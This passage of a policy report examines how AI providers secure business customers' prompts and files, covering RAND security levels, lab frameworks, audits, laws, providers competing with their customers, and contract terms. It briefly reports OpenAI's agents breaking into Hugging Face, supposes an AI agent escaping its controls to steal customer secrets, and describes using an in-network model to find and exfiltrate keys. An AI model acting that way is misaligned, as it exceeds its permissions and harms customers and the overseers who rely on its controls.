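Eleven days of steady outflow gives the security team a fair chance to notice the theft. The tighter cap is plausible for a single server, since writing 5,000 tokens a second, at about four bytes each, takes only 20 kilobytes a second. A model that took 19 months to steal under that cap would be badly out of date, but a key would still get out in a fraction of a second.

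The cap partly protects the pool as a whole. If 1,000 customers have a gigabyte of code each, copying all of it takes as long as copying the weights. But a thief with access to an AI model inside the provider's network could use it to search the code there and send out only the keys. At 100 bytes per customer, the keys would total 100 kilobytes, which would take a tenth of a second to send at the looser cap.

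Ordinary traffic also hides stolen secrets better than it hides weights. A provider has little reason to send weights outside its own data centres, so a long transfer of them to an unknown address is suspicious. Customers' code goes out in answers all day, and a stolen file can look like one more answer. Even for weights, RAND reports a heated debate about limits on outgoing data. Some experts considered them extremely useful and nearly harmless to legitimate use, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive.

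Customer content needs different controls from model weights. A provider can encrypt each customer's stored files with a separate key, limit how many customers' files one employee or program can open in an hour, and raise an alarm when something opens a file no current request needs. It can also delete customer content, which it can't do with the weights of a model it still sells. If customers' use is steady, keeping logs for one day instead of 30 removes about 97 percent of the text a thief would find in them.

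Given these controls, the fact that customers' secrets aren't weights is no reason to exempt them from SL4. The same attackers may target both, though the defences differ. A provider with good outflow limits for its weights still needs other defences for its customers' secrets.

### What the labs promise

Labs don't publicly state which level they have reached, according to *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI. They publish safety frameworks, which describe the protections they intend to have as their models become more dangerous.

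Anthropic introduced its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections in May 2025. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes their purpose as making the models harder to use for catastrophic harm and protecting the weights from theft. That same month, Anthropic changed a footnote so that ASL-3 security did not have to stop sophisticated insiders or insiders working for a state. Before that, it had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The revised standard would not have required protection against an employee like Twitter's Ali Alzabarah, who looked up accounts for Saudi Arabia.

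The standard excluded state programmes that specifically targeted Anthropic, because the company reasoned that its model wouldn't add much to what those states could already do. That may have been true of the model's weights in 2025, but it doesn't apply to customer content, since even a state with excellent hackers and laboratories doesn't already have a foreign company's designs.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December. It promises to maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections. For models that could help skilled teams develop new biological weapons, or automate research on a large scale, it recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" across the industry. Anthropic doesn't commit to following that recommendation if its competitors don't, but it does promise ambitious research projects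 on stopping the best-resourced attackers.

The policy covers catastrophic risk, by which Anthropic means things like existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems. Stealing a thousand companies' source code would badly hurt those companies but would hardly qualify, so customers can't treat the policy as a promise about their files. This doesn't show that their files are badly protected, since Anthropic describes the policy as only one part of its approach to safety.

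OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists customer data, along with model weights and training data, among the critical assets its security programme protects. But the storage and access controls it describes are for unreleased weights: encryption, approval by several people, detailed logs and limits on how fast anyone can query them. The framework's staff screening, monitoring for unusual activity and outside testing are more general and should help customers too. It doesn't give a RAND level for customer data or say how capable an attacker OpenAI expects to keep away from that data.

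OpenAI's later safety documents are mostly about what its models might do. *Path to Astra* (2026), which covers the first model the company rated as having critical hacking ability, deals with criminals who misuse the model and with unauthorised actions by the model. Safeguards against the model could well protect customers if an agent went looking through stored prompts, but they do less to stop a person who has stolen an engineer's login.

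Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, used RAND's scale more directly in the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. It recommended SL2 for models that give substantial help with weapons or cyberattacks, SL3 for models that greatly speed up AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate it. Those levels also concern the theft of weights, so a recommendation of SL3 doesn't imply that a business's uploaded contracts have the same protection.

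### What auditors check

Corporate buyers usually ask for certificates. OpenAI cites SOC 2 Type II reports and ISO 27001 certification, and other large providers offer much the same.

A SOC 2 report gives an independent accountant's opinion on a company's controls. The company describes its own system and chooses controls to satisfy a general set of criteria. For a Type I report, the auditor judges whether those controls are suitably designed on a given date. For Type II, the auditor also tests samples to see whether the controls worked over a period, often six or twelve months. Every report covers security, but confidentiality is optional, so a customer should check that it is included. The company may also leave its subcontractors' controls out of the audit, which matters if a subcontractor decrypts the traffic or stores the logs.

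ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. A certificate shows that a company assesses its risks, gives people responsibility for them and reviews the results. The company decides which parts of its business the certificate covers, and can leave a risk unfixed if it documents why.

FedRAMP is the US government's programme for approving the cloud services that federal agencies use. It prescribes about 400 controls for its High category, which covers data whose loss could be catastrophic for an agency. Each approval applies to a particular service, so a provider may have it for a government version of its chatbot but not for the version it sells to a law firm.

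SOC 2 reports, ISO 27001 certification and FedRAMP approval are all worth having, and a provider with none of them would be a strange choice for confidential work. But they mainly show that certain controls exist and that someone has checked them, not which attackers the controls would stop. Microsoft had all three when the Chinese group Storm-0558 read its customers' email in 2023. RAND includes FedRAMP High as one of dozens of requirements at SL4. At SL3 it includes NIST SP 800-171, the American rules for contractors that hold sensitive but unclassified government information.

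Attack tests provide better evidence. From SL3 up, RAND wants a company to hire an elite outside team, fund it well, show it the design and code, and let it act as an insider. A large customer could ask whether the provider has done this, and whether the team tried to reach customer content or only the weights.

### What the frontier-AI laws require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to companies that train the largest models. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties, and must publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they secure unreleased model weights against unauthorised changes or transfer. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also concentrates on unreleased weights. OpenAI wrote its framework to satisfy both, which helps explain why its detailed controls cover weights and not prompts.

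New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows the same general approach. Neither it nor California's law creates a specific duty to protect customer content. In California, even a theft of model weights is a reportable critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury.

Under the laws' definitions of catastrophe, whether a theft counts can depend on whether an AI or a person commits it. OpenAI counts an incident as severe harm if a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, and it includes conduct by a model that would be theft if a person did it. A theft of $2 billion worth of customers' secrets might qualify if an AI agent escaped its controls and stole them, but probably wouldn't if a criminal gang took the same files with an engineer's password, even though the customers would lose just as much.

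OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asks governments to go further and require model developers, companies that host models, and businesses that build on them to secure the systems they control. A duty to secure systems could cover logs and caches as well as weights. It could also apply to hosts such as Fireworks, which falls outside SB 53 unless it trains very large models of its own.

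### What SL4 and SL5 would cost

The lower levels are mostly good practice, much of which many companies already follow. At SL4 the requirements begin to affect everyone's work. RAND expects companies to check the hardware and software on sensitive devices, ban personal devices near the machines that store weights, test some employees' honesty and vet investors. The security team must be able to overrule people who want to release a product sooner.

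Limiting staff access causes the most friction. Some of RAND's experts insisted that model weights can't be secure unless a company cuts the number of people authorised to use them to the low tens. Others considered that unnecessary or unworkable. The cut would be harder for customer content, because a provider needs reviewers in many languages and engineers on every shift. It would have to replace some of them with software or accept slower support.

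The strictest security levels for know-how are harder on the people who hold it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list shielded rooms, government-standard vetting, and restrictions on researchers' travel and communications. A researcher with offers from several labs might reasonably choose one that lets them go to conferences. Some measures may also need a government's help, and new buildings and vetting programmes can take years to prepare.

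OpenAI has published figures on the time and computing that tighter controls take. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company paused runs that could execute code or reach the internet, then spent weeks moving work into better-isolated systems. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in part of OpenAI's training and a longer hold on its largest planned run, which resumed on 28 August. New monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing as the models it monitors.

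Anthropic has also delayed training its latest model by at least six weeks, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Delays the Training of Its Latest AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2026). *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company could extend the delay if it was dissatisfied with its safety and security progress by January. Both companies were dealing largely with what their own models might do, so these examples don't show what a provider would have to give up to reach SL4. But some of the work, such as isolating networks and removing standing access, would also make theft by outsiders harder.

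A lab that accepts such delays alone may lose ground to one that doesn't. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic gave this as its main reason for rewriting its policy in February 2026. Earlier versions committed it to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. The argument is weaker for customer content. Better protection for the weights mostly benefits the public, who don't pay for it, but customers might pay more for a provider that protects their secrets better, if they could tell which one did.

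SL5 has a more basic problem, which is that customers need access to their content. SL5 relies on keeping stored weights on a network with no connection to the outside world, and RAND exempts weights in production use because customers have to reach the model. A provider could isolate an archive that nobody opens, but it would have little reason to keep it. RAND also puts security ahead of availability at this level, and even forbids engineers to connect outside equipment to the isolated network to fix a critical fault. A hospital or an airline might not accept longer outages in exchange for better protection from spies.

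The cost also affects how many providers there are. A company with billions in revenue can spread the cost of four independent layers of defence over millions of customers, but a small host can't. If governments or large buyers insisted on SL4 from every provider, some small hosts would close or sell to bigger ones, leaving their customers' secrets with fewer, larger providers.

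## The provider as competitor: conflicts of interest and leverage

RAND's security levels measure how well a provider protects what it holds from others. They don't limit what the provider itself does with its customers' secrets, and providers can have commercial reasons to look at them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell finished products as well as access to models, so a company that builds its software on one of those models may later have to compete with the model's maker.

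### How a provider could learn a trade

In *Replacement Through Knowledge Acquisition*, Stanford law students Dinneen and Vagle (2026) describe how an AI lab could learn a trade from its paying customers and then enter that trade. They argue that labs have the incentive and opportunity to do this, but say it is unclear whether any lab does, or to what extent.

Investors value AI labs on the assumption that revenue will keep rising very fast, which gives the labs an incentive to compete with their customers. Selling the same general model to more industries may not sustain that growth, and the next step would be to sell the products that customers now build on the model. Customer information could help a lab improve the model, making customers more dependent on it, and could supply the expertise needed to compete with them.

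The risk is greatest when a firm sends the provider material close to what it sells, such as a software company's code, a law firm's strategy or a fund's reasoning about an investment. A provider could also combine what different employees send. An engineer's bug report, a draft press release and a sales forecast may each reveal little, but together they could reveal a product launch.

Dinneen and Vagle distinguish open and hidden ways a provider could obtain customers' data for training. A customer might agree to share its data in return for payment or a specialised model. A dominant provider could also make sharing a condition of access, and a dependent customer might feel unable to refuse. Or a provider could secretly use the data by breaking the contract or exploiting a gap in its wording. Customers would struggle to notice, because only the provider knows what it used in training.

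They also ask whether the lab would need to store customers' data to learn from it. Labs currently train models in separate runs and release each version with fixed weights, so a lab that wanted to learn from customers' prompts would have to keep them until the next run. With continual learning, a method still in development, a model could update its weights from conversations as they happen. A provider could then learn from a customer and truthfully say it had kept no copy of the prompts. A ban on training would still rule this out, but zero data retention (ZDR) alone would not.

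The argument gives a lab more reason to enter a customer's market than to use that customer's secrets. Forgepoint Capital, an investment firm, suspects that business data provides too little useful training material once a lab has anonymised it as its contracts require. As evidence, it cites the large sums that labs pay firms such as Mercor for data made by experts. A lab that can hire lawyers through Mercor can train a model to review contracts without using a customer's files. This makes secret use of customer data less likely, but a legal software company could withhold all its data and still face the lab as a competitor.

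### Executives with something to sell

Three executives and investors gave similar warnings in July 2026. Alex Karp, chief executive of the data-analysis company Palantir, told CNBC on 1 July that the labs were extracting what makes their customers valuable and charging high prices for it. Tom's Hardware reports that he dismissed Silicon Valley's assurances about data as "B.S."

Satya Nadella of Microsoft followed with an essay on what he called the reverse information paradox. The economist Kenneth Arrow described the original paradox in 1962. A buyer can't judge what information is worth without seeing it, but no longer needs to pay after seeing it, so the seller risks giving it away. Poppastring's *Reverse Information Paradox by Satya Nadella* quotes Nadella's argument that with AI the risk falls on the buyer, who has to reveal proprietary knowledge to get useful answers. By contrast,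 a company that bought Word could write contracts in it without revealing them to Microsoft.

Nadella is most concerned about corrections. When an employee explains why a model's answer is wrong, a single sentence can contain years of experience. *Big Tech’s top executives warn enterprises are giving away too much* (Nolan, 2026) quotes him as saying that models learn from these corrections, as well as from prompts and the tools that agents use. Models can learn from this data if the provider trains on it, but OpenAI and Anthropic say they don't train on business customers' data.

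David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House adviser on AI, said Karp was "exactly right". According to Benzinga's *David Sacks Says Palantir's Alex Karp Was 'Exactly Right' to Warn Enterprises*, he called OpenAI and Anthropic a "duopoly" and cited the design-software company Figma as a warning. Figma had built Claude into its products, and Anthropic's chief product officer, Mike Krieger, sat on Figma's board. Shopifreaks' *Anthropic CPO Mike Krieger resigned from Figma’s board* (2026) reports that he resigned on 14 April, the day The Information reported that Anthropic was planning design tools. Anthropic then launched Claude Design.

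The Figma case shows that a lab can become a competitor of its own customer and partner, but not that Anthropic used Figma's prompts. As a Figma director, Krieger would have seen the company's plans and accounts, which would be more useful to a rival than most prompts, but there is no evidence that he passed any of this on. Anthropic could also have learned from Figma's public products that designers want AI tools.

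All three men would benefit if companies took their advice. Microsoft sells the private cloud environments that Nadella recommends, along with software for switching between models. According to ProMarket, a publication on competition policy, if models become cheap and interchangeable, their makers lose pricing power and more of the profit goes to the companies that supply computing and tools. Microsoft has also invested billions in both OpenAI and Anthropic, so it would lose something if the labs suffered. Like the labs, it holds customer content and competes with many of its customers.

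Palantir's main product lets companies use different models without, in its words, exposing their "alpha", the knowledge that gives them an edge. Karp gave his interview the same week Palantir announced a larger partnership with Nvidia to build custom models for government agencies, according to the Fort Worth Star-Telegram. Axios' *The revolt against U.S. AI labs* (2026) describes Palantir as both a partner of the labs and their competitor for business and government customers.

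Sacks invests in startups, which may depend on the labs' models or compete with their products. He had also been much less worried eleven months earlier. Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) quotes him as welcoming five American companies "vigorously competing" on the best models, though he added that this could change.

The warnings could be right even though those making them have an interest in the matter. But the Figma case doesn't show a lab building a product from a business customer's confidential content, and a buyer should want an example that does.

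### Learning without training

The labs' denials are mainly about training. *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy* (Forlini, 2026) reports that many data security experts see subtler ways for the labs to learn how their customers operate. For example, a startup might sell law firms contract-review software that sends every contract to a lab's model.

The lab might infer from its usage statistics that demand for contract review is growing, but it would learn little from them about how the software works. OpenAI already uses such statistics to understand demand, at least among ChatGPT users. Axios' *OpenAI wants to be a scientific research partner* (2026) describes an internal analysis of a random sample of anonymised conversations from 2025, in which weekly messages on advanced science topics grew by nearly 47 percent over the year. OpenAI published the figure in a report that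 promoted its models as scientific collaborators.

Clustered summaries of conversations reveal more, and in December 2024 Anthropic described Clio, a system that produces them. A model first notes features of each conversation, such as its topic, leaving out private details. The system then groups similar conversations, and a model writes a title and description for each group. The system drops groups that come from too few users and arranges the rest into broader categories. Anthropic's staff can then study patterns of use without reading the conversations. When Anthropic ran Clio on a million consumer conversations, the largest category was web and mobile app development.

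Clio has good uses, such as finding coordinated abuse that no single conversation would reveal. In September 2025, Anthropic published a similar analysis of business traffic through its API for its research on AI and the economy. A product team could learn a lot from such summaries. If there were a large group called "checking commercial leases for break clauses", in which users often corrected the model, the team could see that people want this task done and that current tools do it badly. Dinneen and Vagle point out that it is unclear whether summaries like these count as customer content under Anthropic's contract, since the customer neither submitted them nor received them as answers.

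A lab could also turn the model's mistakes into a test set. It could collect 500 clauses that the model had misread, test new versions on them, and release the version that did best, without training on any of the clauses. The startup would get the better model too, so the lab's own product would gain no special advantage, but anybody would find it easier to compete with the startup.

The material most useful to a rival is the standing instructions the startup sends to the model with every request. They might run to thousands of words on which clauses partners want flagged and which phrasings confuse the model. Someone at the lab could read them in an hour and save months of trial and error. Staff or contractors would need permission to read them, and the contract should forbid using them to develop a rival product. But *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reports, based on leaked documents,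 that people were reading consumers' ChatGPT prompts to improve OpenAI's models.

Contracts therefore give the clearest protection to the most detailed material, and much less to statistics and summaries. That may be enough for a startup with a clever method that rivals couldn't guess. It helps less if the startup's main advantage is having found a profitable market first, because a lab with plenty of money and engineers may only need to know which market to enter.

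### Amazon's sellers

Amazon has faced a similar accusation over its marketplace, where it sells its own goods alongside those of other companies. In 2019 one of its lawyers told Congress that it didn't use individual sellers' data to compete with them directly. In April 2020 the Wall Street Journal reported, based on documents and interviews with former staff, that employees developing Amazon's own brands had used such data. Amazon said this would break its rules and opened an internal investigation.

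The case shows that aggregate figures can give little protection. Amazon's rules let staff see combined data for a product with more than one seller. The Journal found that one small company had made almost all the sales of a car-boot organiser, so the combined figures were nearly identical to that company's own. Clustered summaries of AI use could have the same weakness. A group might contain thousands of conversations from hundreds of people, all using one startup's software. To protect businesses, a provider would have to set a minimum number of companies per group and limit each company's share of the conversations.

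The European Commission accused Amazon of using sellers' private data to guide its own retail decisions, and Amazon promised to stop. Dinneen and Vagle call the case their argument "in miniature". The comparison is fair, but AI providers hold more revealing material. Amazon had data on sales and prices, while an AI provider may also have the product's design.

### The Navier–Stokes dispute

In September 2026 a mathematician raised the possibility that his prompts had helped an AI lab overtake him in work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. A $1 million Millennium Prize Problem asks whether a smooth flow can "blow up", meaning that its speed grows without limit in a finite time. On 8 September OpenAI published a proof that it can, if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

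Twelve hours earlier, according to Quanta Magazine, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had announced solutions to several closely related problems. He had worked with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at OpenAI's rival Anthropic, though Buckmaster calls the work a personal collaboration. One result was a blow-up for the Euler equations, which leave out a fluid's internal friction. They had used several AI models, including OpenAI's coding tool, Codex.

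Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* quotes Buckmaster's account of a conversation with OpenAI employees before the announcements. He and Alpöge had put all their drafts into Codex, so he asked whether OpenAI's model had been trained on those sessions or had access to them. They told him the model did not look up user data. He says he asked again about training and got no answer. He was suspicious because OpenAI's proof used a smooth outside force, as his own work did, and he knew of almost nobody else trying that approach. But he says he doesn't know whether OpenAI used his data, and that he isn't accusing anyone.

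OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives a different explanation. On 1 September, its researchers heard a rumour that somebody had solved two of the prize problems, and they assigned a new internal model to all the open ones. They gave separate groups of AI agents the four official versions of the Navier–Stokes problem, two of which allow an outside force. About 100 agents first found a blow-up for the Euler equations with no outside force, so OpenAI moved more agents to Navier–Stokes. A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof 88 hours after the effort began.

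OpenAI said that its researchers and agents did not see the pair's work before it was public and accessed no specific user data to solve the problem. It said de-identified data from the pair's use of its products was unlikely to have helped improve its models, but that it could not rule this out. A day later, it told the New York Times that Buckmaster's Codex prompts "over the last two months" could not possibly have influenced the system, including through training.

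The two statements may be consistent. If OpenAI had stopped collecting training data in early July, it could rule out having used later prompts but not earlier ones. Buckmaster had worked on the project for most of a year, so the second statement does not cover many months of drafts. But he dates the main breakthrough to 15 August, which falls within the two months it does cover. If the second statement is true, OpenAI's model was not trained on the most valuable drafts.

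The similar approaches also have an innocent explanation. Quanta Magazine reports that both teams relied heavily on a strategy that the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed in published work. The Euler results also differ, since Buckmaster and Alpöge's uses an outside force and OpenAI's does not. OpenAI says that news of the pair's progress did influence it, but as a rumour. The belief that somebody had solved such a problem was enough for the company to start a project that cost "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

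A second mathematician, Andreas Thom of TU Dresden, has a similar complaint about a result in group theory that OpenAI announced in August. Notebookcheck's *Plainly dishonest* (2026) reports that he had discussed related work with ChatGPT for months and was surprised that OpenAI's model took the same approach. He had switched off training on 29 June, but the setting doesn't cover earlier chats. When he asked OpenAI whether his chats had entered the training data or been available to the system, a researcher replied in one line that this did not happen. Thom thinks the answer addressed only direct access, and wants OpenAI to disclose the basis for it. InternetUA's *Математик Андреас Том просить OpenAI довести, що вона не використала його роботу* (2026) adds that OpenAI had acknowledged relying heavily on his published work, which again could explain the overlap. Thom also objects that de-identifying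 his chats would leave the mathematical ideas in them intact.

The type of account would be the easiest thing to check, because by default OpenAI trains only on content from personal accounts. Popular AI (2026), in *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem*, notes that this includes Codex. Buckmaster didn't mention in his public statement which type he used. If it was a business account, or a personal one with training switched off throughout, any training on his drafts would have broken OpenAI's rules.

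OpenAI has the better evidence. An independent examiner could search the training data for the drafts and anything derived from them, and check the access logs for the two men's accounts. The 2.7 million messages the agents exchanged might show where the idea of using a force first appeared, and whether an agent took it from a published paper. They couldn't show what the model learned in training, so the training records matter more. In principle, OpenAI could also retrain the model without the drafts and repeat the attempt, but that would be extremely expensive.

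As things stand, the published work is enough to explain the overlap, so the dispute is weak evidence that OpenAI used anybody's drafts, but it does show how hard it is for a user to find out. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* gave the company zero for disclosing how it acquires training data, and quotes OpenAI's general statement that some of it comes from users. A business that suspected a lab of copying its product would have the same difficulty, and probably less public attention to help it get answers.

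### Leverage

A provider can also put pressure on customers without learning any of their secrets. When it releases a much better model, it can attach new terms, and customers have to accept them or use a worse model. Anthropic's 30-day retention rule for its most capable models is an example. Forlini quotes an adviser to business customers who described "an almost allergic reaction" to it. Anthropic gives safety as the reason and says it doesn't train on the retained data. Dinneen and Vagle worry that a provider with no close rival could impose harsher terms with less justification.

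A provider can also take the harsher step of cutting off a customer's access. In June 2025 Windsurf, the maker of a popular coding tool, said that Anthropic had withdrawn nearly all of Windsurf's direct access to several Claude models with less than five days' notice. OpenAI was reportedly about to buy Windsurf for $3 billion. Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI, and that Anthropic was short of computing capacity and preferred to reserve it for lasting partners. Windsurf had to look for capacity elsewhere and ask some users to supply their own Claude keys.

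Anthropic's reason was understandable, since few companies would willingly supply their main competitor. But Windsurf still belonged to its founders and investors, and its customers had done nothing to cause the dispute. Anthropic also sold a competing product, Claude Code. OpenAI's purchase fell through in July, which shows that a customer can lose a supplier because of a deal that is never completed. Another startup, Cognition, then bought Windsurf and announced that the tool had full access to Claude again.

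A provider has more leverage when it knows the customer's position. Suppose a company is negotiating a three-year contract, and moving to another provider would cost it $3 million in engineering work. If the provider knows this, it can charge almost $1 million a year more than its rivals, and the company still wouldn't save money by leaving. The provider could estimate the switching cost from the features the company's software uses, without reading any prompts. If it did read the prompts, it might find the company's own analysis of whether to switch.

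Similar conflicts could arise in investment and politics. A lab that invests in startups could see which ones were growing before other investors did. A lab that lobbies on AI laws might hold its opponents' draft submissions. Nolan reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has given more than $100 million to a campaign group that opposes stricter AI rules, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has given $1 million to one that supports them. OpenAI describes Brockman's role as personal. There is no public evidence that a lab has used customer content for investing or lobbying, but customers would have almost no way to detect such use.

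### Why a provider might hold back

Much of a company's knowledge never appears in a prompt. An experienced lawyer knows which judge dislikes long filings and when a client is about to lose patience, and may never have written either down. Dinneen and Vagle accept that a provider might be unable to reconstruct such tacit knowledge from customers' inputs. Agents could weaken this protection, because they record each step of the work and the corrections people make. A lab would still need sales staff, licences and clients' trust to open a law firm, but it would need much less to sell software to law firms.

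Competition between providers also helps protect customers. After customers objected to Anthropic's retention rule, OpenAI promoted its own zero data retention (ZDR) offer in August to win them over. Such a response would be less likely if one lab had a long lead. Competition also does more to improve terms that customers can read than to prevent hidden uses of their data.

A provider caught secretly copying a customer's product could lose many other customers. Suppose a lab earns $50 billion a year from businesses and could make an extra $500 million a year by copying one customer's product. If discovery would cost it 5 percent of its business revenue, or $2.5 billion a year, copying pays only if the chance of discovery is below 20 percent. That risk should deter a lab from anything that many employees would know about. It is less likely to deter a product manager from looking through some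 summaries, which would be hard to discover and easy to excuse.

A lab's entry into a market can also benefit everyone except the companies already there. In a comparable case, the economists Feng Zhu and Qihong Liu found in 2018 that Amazon tended to start selling the marketplace products that were already popular and well reviewed. Its entry lowered shipping costs and increased demand for those products, but the affected sellers tended to offer fewer products afterwards.

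AI could follow the same pattern. If a lab builds cheaper contract-review software from public sources and the work of lawyers it has hired, law firms gain and the startup loses to ordinary competition. If the lab copies the startup's confidential instructions, law firms may gain just as much at first, but the next startup will have less reason to spend months developing such instructions if it expects its AI provider to take them.

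## What contracts and the law protect

A startup that fears its AI provider will copy its product has to rely mainly on the contract, and on general law where the contract falls short. Most customers are too small to negotiate, so they accept the standard terms. ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to such terms, found that OpenAI's January 2026 agreement and Anthropic's June 2025 agreement were still in force on 21 October 2026.

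### "Customer content" and "train"

Under its *Commercial Terms of Service*, Anthropic "may not train models on Customer Content from Services". Customer content means "submissions" by the customer or its users and the "responses generated" to them. OpenAI makes a broader promise in its services agreement, which is not to use customer content to "develop or improve the Services" unless the customer explicitly agrees.

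Prompts, uploaded files and answers plainly count as customer content under both contracts. So does the output of a command that a coding agent runs on a developer's laptop, because the customer's own program submits it. It's less clear whether the definitions cover material the provider creates for itself, such as misuse scores or Clio's summaries. Dinneen and Vagle also doubt that the definitions cover metadata and patterns of behaviour.

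The verbs leave gaps too. "Train" covers adjusting a model's weights, but it may not cover using customers' files to write a test, tune the standing instructions in the provider's own products, or decide which model should answer which request. "Develop or improve" covers most of these uses, but only for the "Services", which OpenAI defined in May 2025 as its products for businesses and developers. Read literally, that definition leaves out consumer ChatGPT and unreleased research models.

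Dinneen and Vagle conclude that these agreements don't adequately protect businesses. They are right about the training clauses, but both contracts also treat customer content as confidential information, which the provider may use only to exercise its rights and perform its obligations under the contract. A lab that collected a legal startup's files to test a rival product could hardly claim to be performing its contract with the startup. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement also let it use customer content only as needed to provide the service, comply with the law, enforce its policies and prevent abuse. The main gaps are therefore derived data and uncertainty about what "providing the service" includes.

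Customers can also give up protection without noticing. If a lawyer explains to the model in a chat how it misread a lease, the explanation is customer content, but if the lawyer submits the same explanation through a feedback form, OpenAI may exploit it "without restriction or compensation". Nadella's warning was about this kind of correction. Under Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, a customer that switches on the Development Partner Program lets Anthropic train on whatever the customer submits.

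### Listing what the provider may do

Dinneen and Vagle recommend defining customer content more broadly and replacing lists of forbidden uses with lists of permitted ones. Suppose the startup's contract says only that the provider may not train models on customer content. A redraft could read:

> The provider may use customer information only to (a) answer the customer's requests and run features the customer has turned on; (b) detect and investigate misuse of the customer's account; (c) repair faults in the service; (d) comply with the law; and (e) count requests and tokens for billing and capacity planning. Any other use requires the customer's signed consent. Customer information includes anything the provider derives from the customer's use of the service, even if it no longer identifies the customer.

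The two versions treat the provider's possible uses quite differently:

| What the provider does | Narrow clause | Redraft |
|---|---|---|
| Trains a model on the startup's prompts | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Builds a test from answers the startup's users corrected | Arguably allowed | Forbidden |
| Reads the startup's standing instructions and writes similar ones | Arguably allowed | Forbidden |
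| Plans a product from summaries of many customers' chats | Arguably allowed | Forbidden |
| Writes artificial examples based on the startup's files and trains on those | Unclear | Forbidden |
| Estimates from usage data how hard it would be for the startup to leave | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Counts tokens for the monthly bill | Allowed | Allowed |

If the contract also has a confidentiality clause, some of the "arguably allowed" uses would probably break it. With the redraft, the startup doesn't have to win that argument. The redraft also covers methods nobody has invented yet, because it bans every use that isn't on the list.

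Providers could reasonably object to item (b). A provider can use an attack on one customer to train a misuse filter that protects the others, and the redraft wouldn't allow that without consent. Many customers would probably consent if the provider used the material for nothing else. The startup should worry more about item (a), because a provider could describe almost any improvement as part of answering requests. The startup could add that the provider may use the startup's information only to answer the startup's own requests.

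Even large buyers don't get stronger protection on every point. In Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* for US federal agencies, the company guarantees that its overall security won't materially decrease during an order, and most changes to the main terms need both sides' signatures. But the training clause is the same single sentence that other commercial customers get.

### De-identified data

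Removing names from data does little to protect a company's methods. Brown (2026), in *Customer data for AI use*, gives the example of a manufacturer that lets a technology company use 20 years of equipment-failure records. Even without names, customer identifiers or serial numbers, the records could reveal that a certain combination of vibration, temperature and maintenance history predicts a failure three weeks later.

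Brown calls it a "knowledge leak" when a competitor never receives the manufacturer's files but buys an AI system that learned from them. To prevent this, the contract has to limit what the provider's systems may learn. A clause saying that the customer owns its data isn't enough, and neither is a duty to delete the files when the contract ends. De-identified business records also have a market price. Brown's article links to a report that Google planned to buy such data from Spirit Airlines for $10 million.

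The providers' privacy terms don't fill the gap. OpenAI (2025) promises in its data processing addendum that, where American privacy laws apply, it will take measures against linking de-identified data to a person or household. The promise doesn't cover linking the data to a company.

### What a broken promise costs

The contracts also differ in what a customer can recover, how quickly the provider must tell the customer about a theft, and how easily the provider can change the terms. OpenAI's entries on liability and changes to the terms are from its May 2025 agreement. The January 2026 version keeps the liability cap of 12 months' fees.

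| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Most a customer can recover | 12 months' fees, with no cap for gross negligence or wilful misconduct | 12 months' fees |
| Lost profits after a breach of confidentiality | Recoverable up to the cap | Excluded |
| Notice of a security breach | "Without undue delay", for personal data | Within 48 hours, for personal data |
| Changes to the terms | At least 30 days' notice if OpenAI considers them material | 30 days after posting |
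| Audit by the customer | Up to once a year, where data protection law requires it | Usually up to once a year |

Suppose each of the 1,000 companies in the earlier pool pays its provider $200,000 a year and loses secrets worth $2 million in a single theft. Each could recover at most $200,000, so together they would lose $2 billion and recover no more than $200 million. They would also have to bring their claims separately, because both providers require arbitration and rule out class actions.

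The cap on damages may not protect a provider that deliberately steals a customer's secrets. OpenAI's exception for wilful misconduct would remove the cap. Anthropic's terms have no such exception, but they apply only as far as the law allows, and California law governs most of its contracts outside Europe. In 2025 the state's supreme court ruled that a contract can't limit damages for wilful injury, although it can limit them for a pure breach of contract. A customer might therefore escape Anthropic's cap by proving that the company had deliberately stolen a trade secret, but probably not by proving only a breach of the training clause.

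The customer may even have to pay if someone sues the provider over material the customer submitted. Anthropic's customers guarantee that they have the right to submit everything they send, and agree to defend the company against claims over it. If an employee uploads a partner's designs in breach of a confidentiality agreement and the partner sues Anthropic, the customer generally has to pay for Anthropic's defence and any judgment against it.

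Anthropic's *Data Processing Addendum* (2025) applies the 48-hour notice deadline only to breaches of personal data. The theft of a code repository would usually trigger it, because Git records the name and email address of whoever made each change, but the theft of an access key or chemical formula might not. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* (2024) also required the company to notify customers promptly if it knew of or suspected a breach of any confidential information, but the current terms omit that sentence. It is probably the most useful clause for a company with access keys in its prompts to request.

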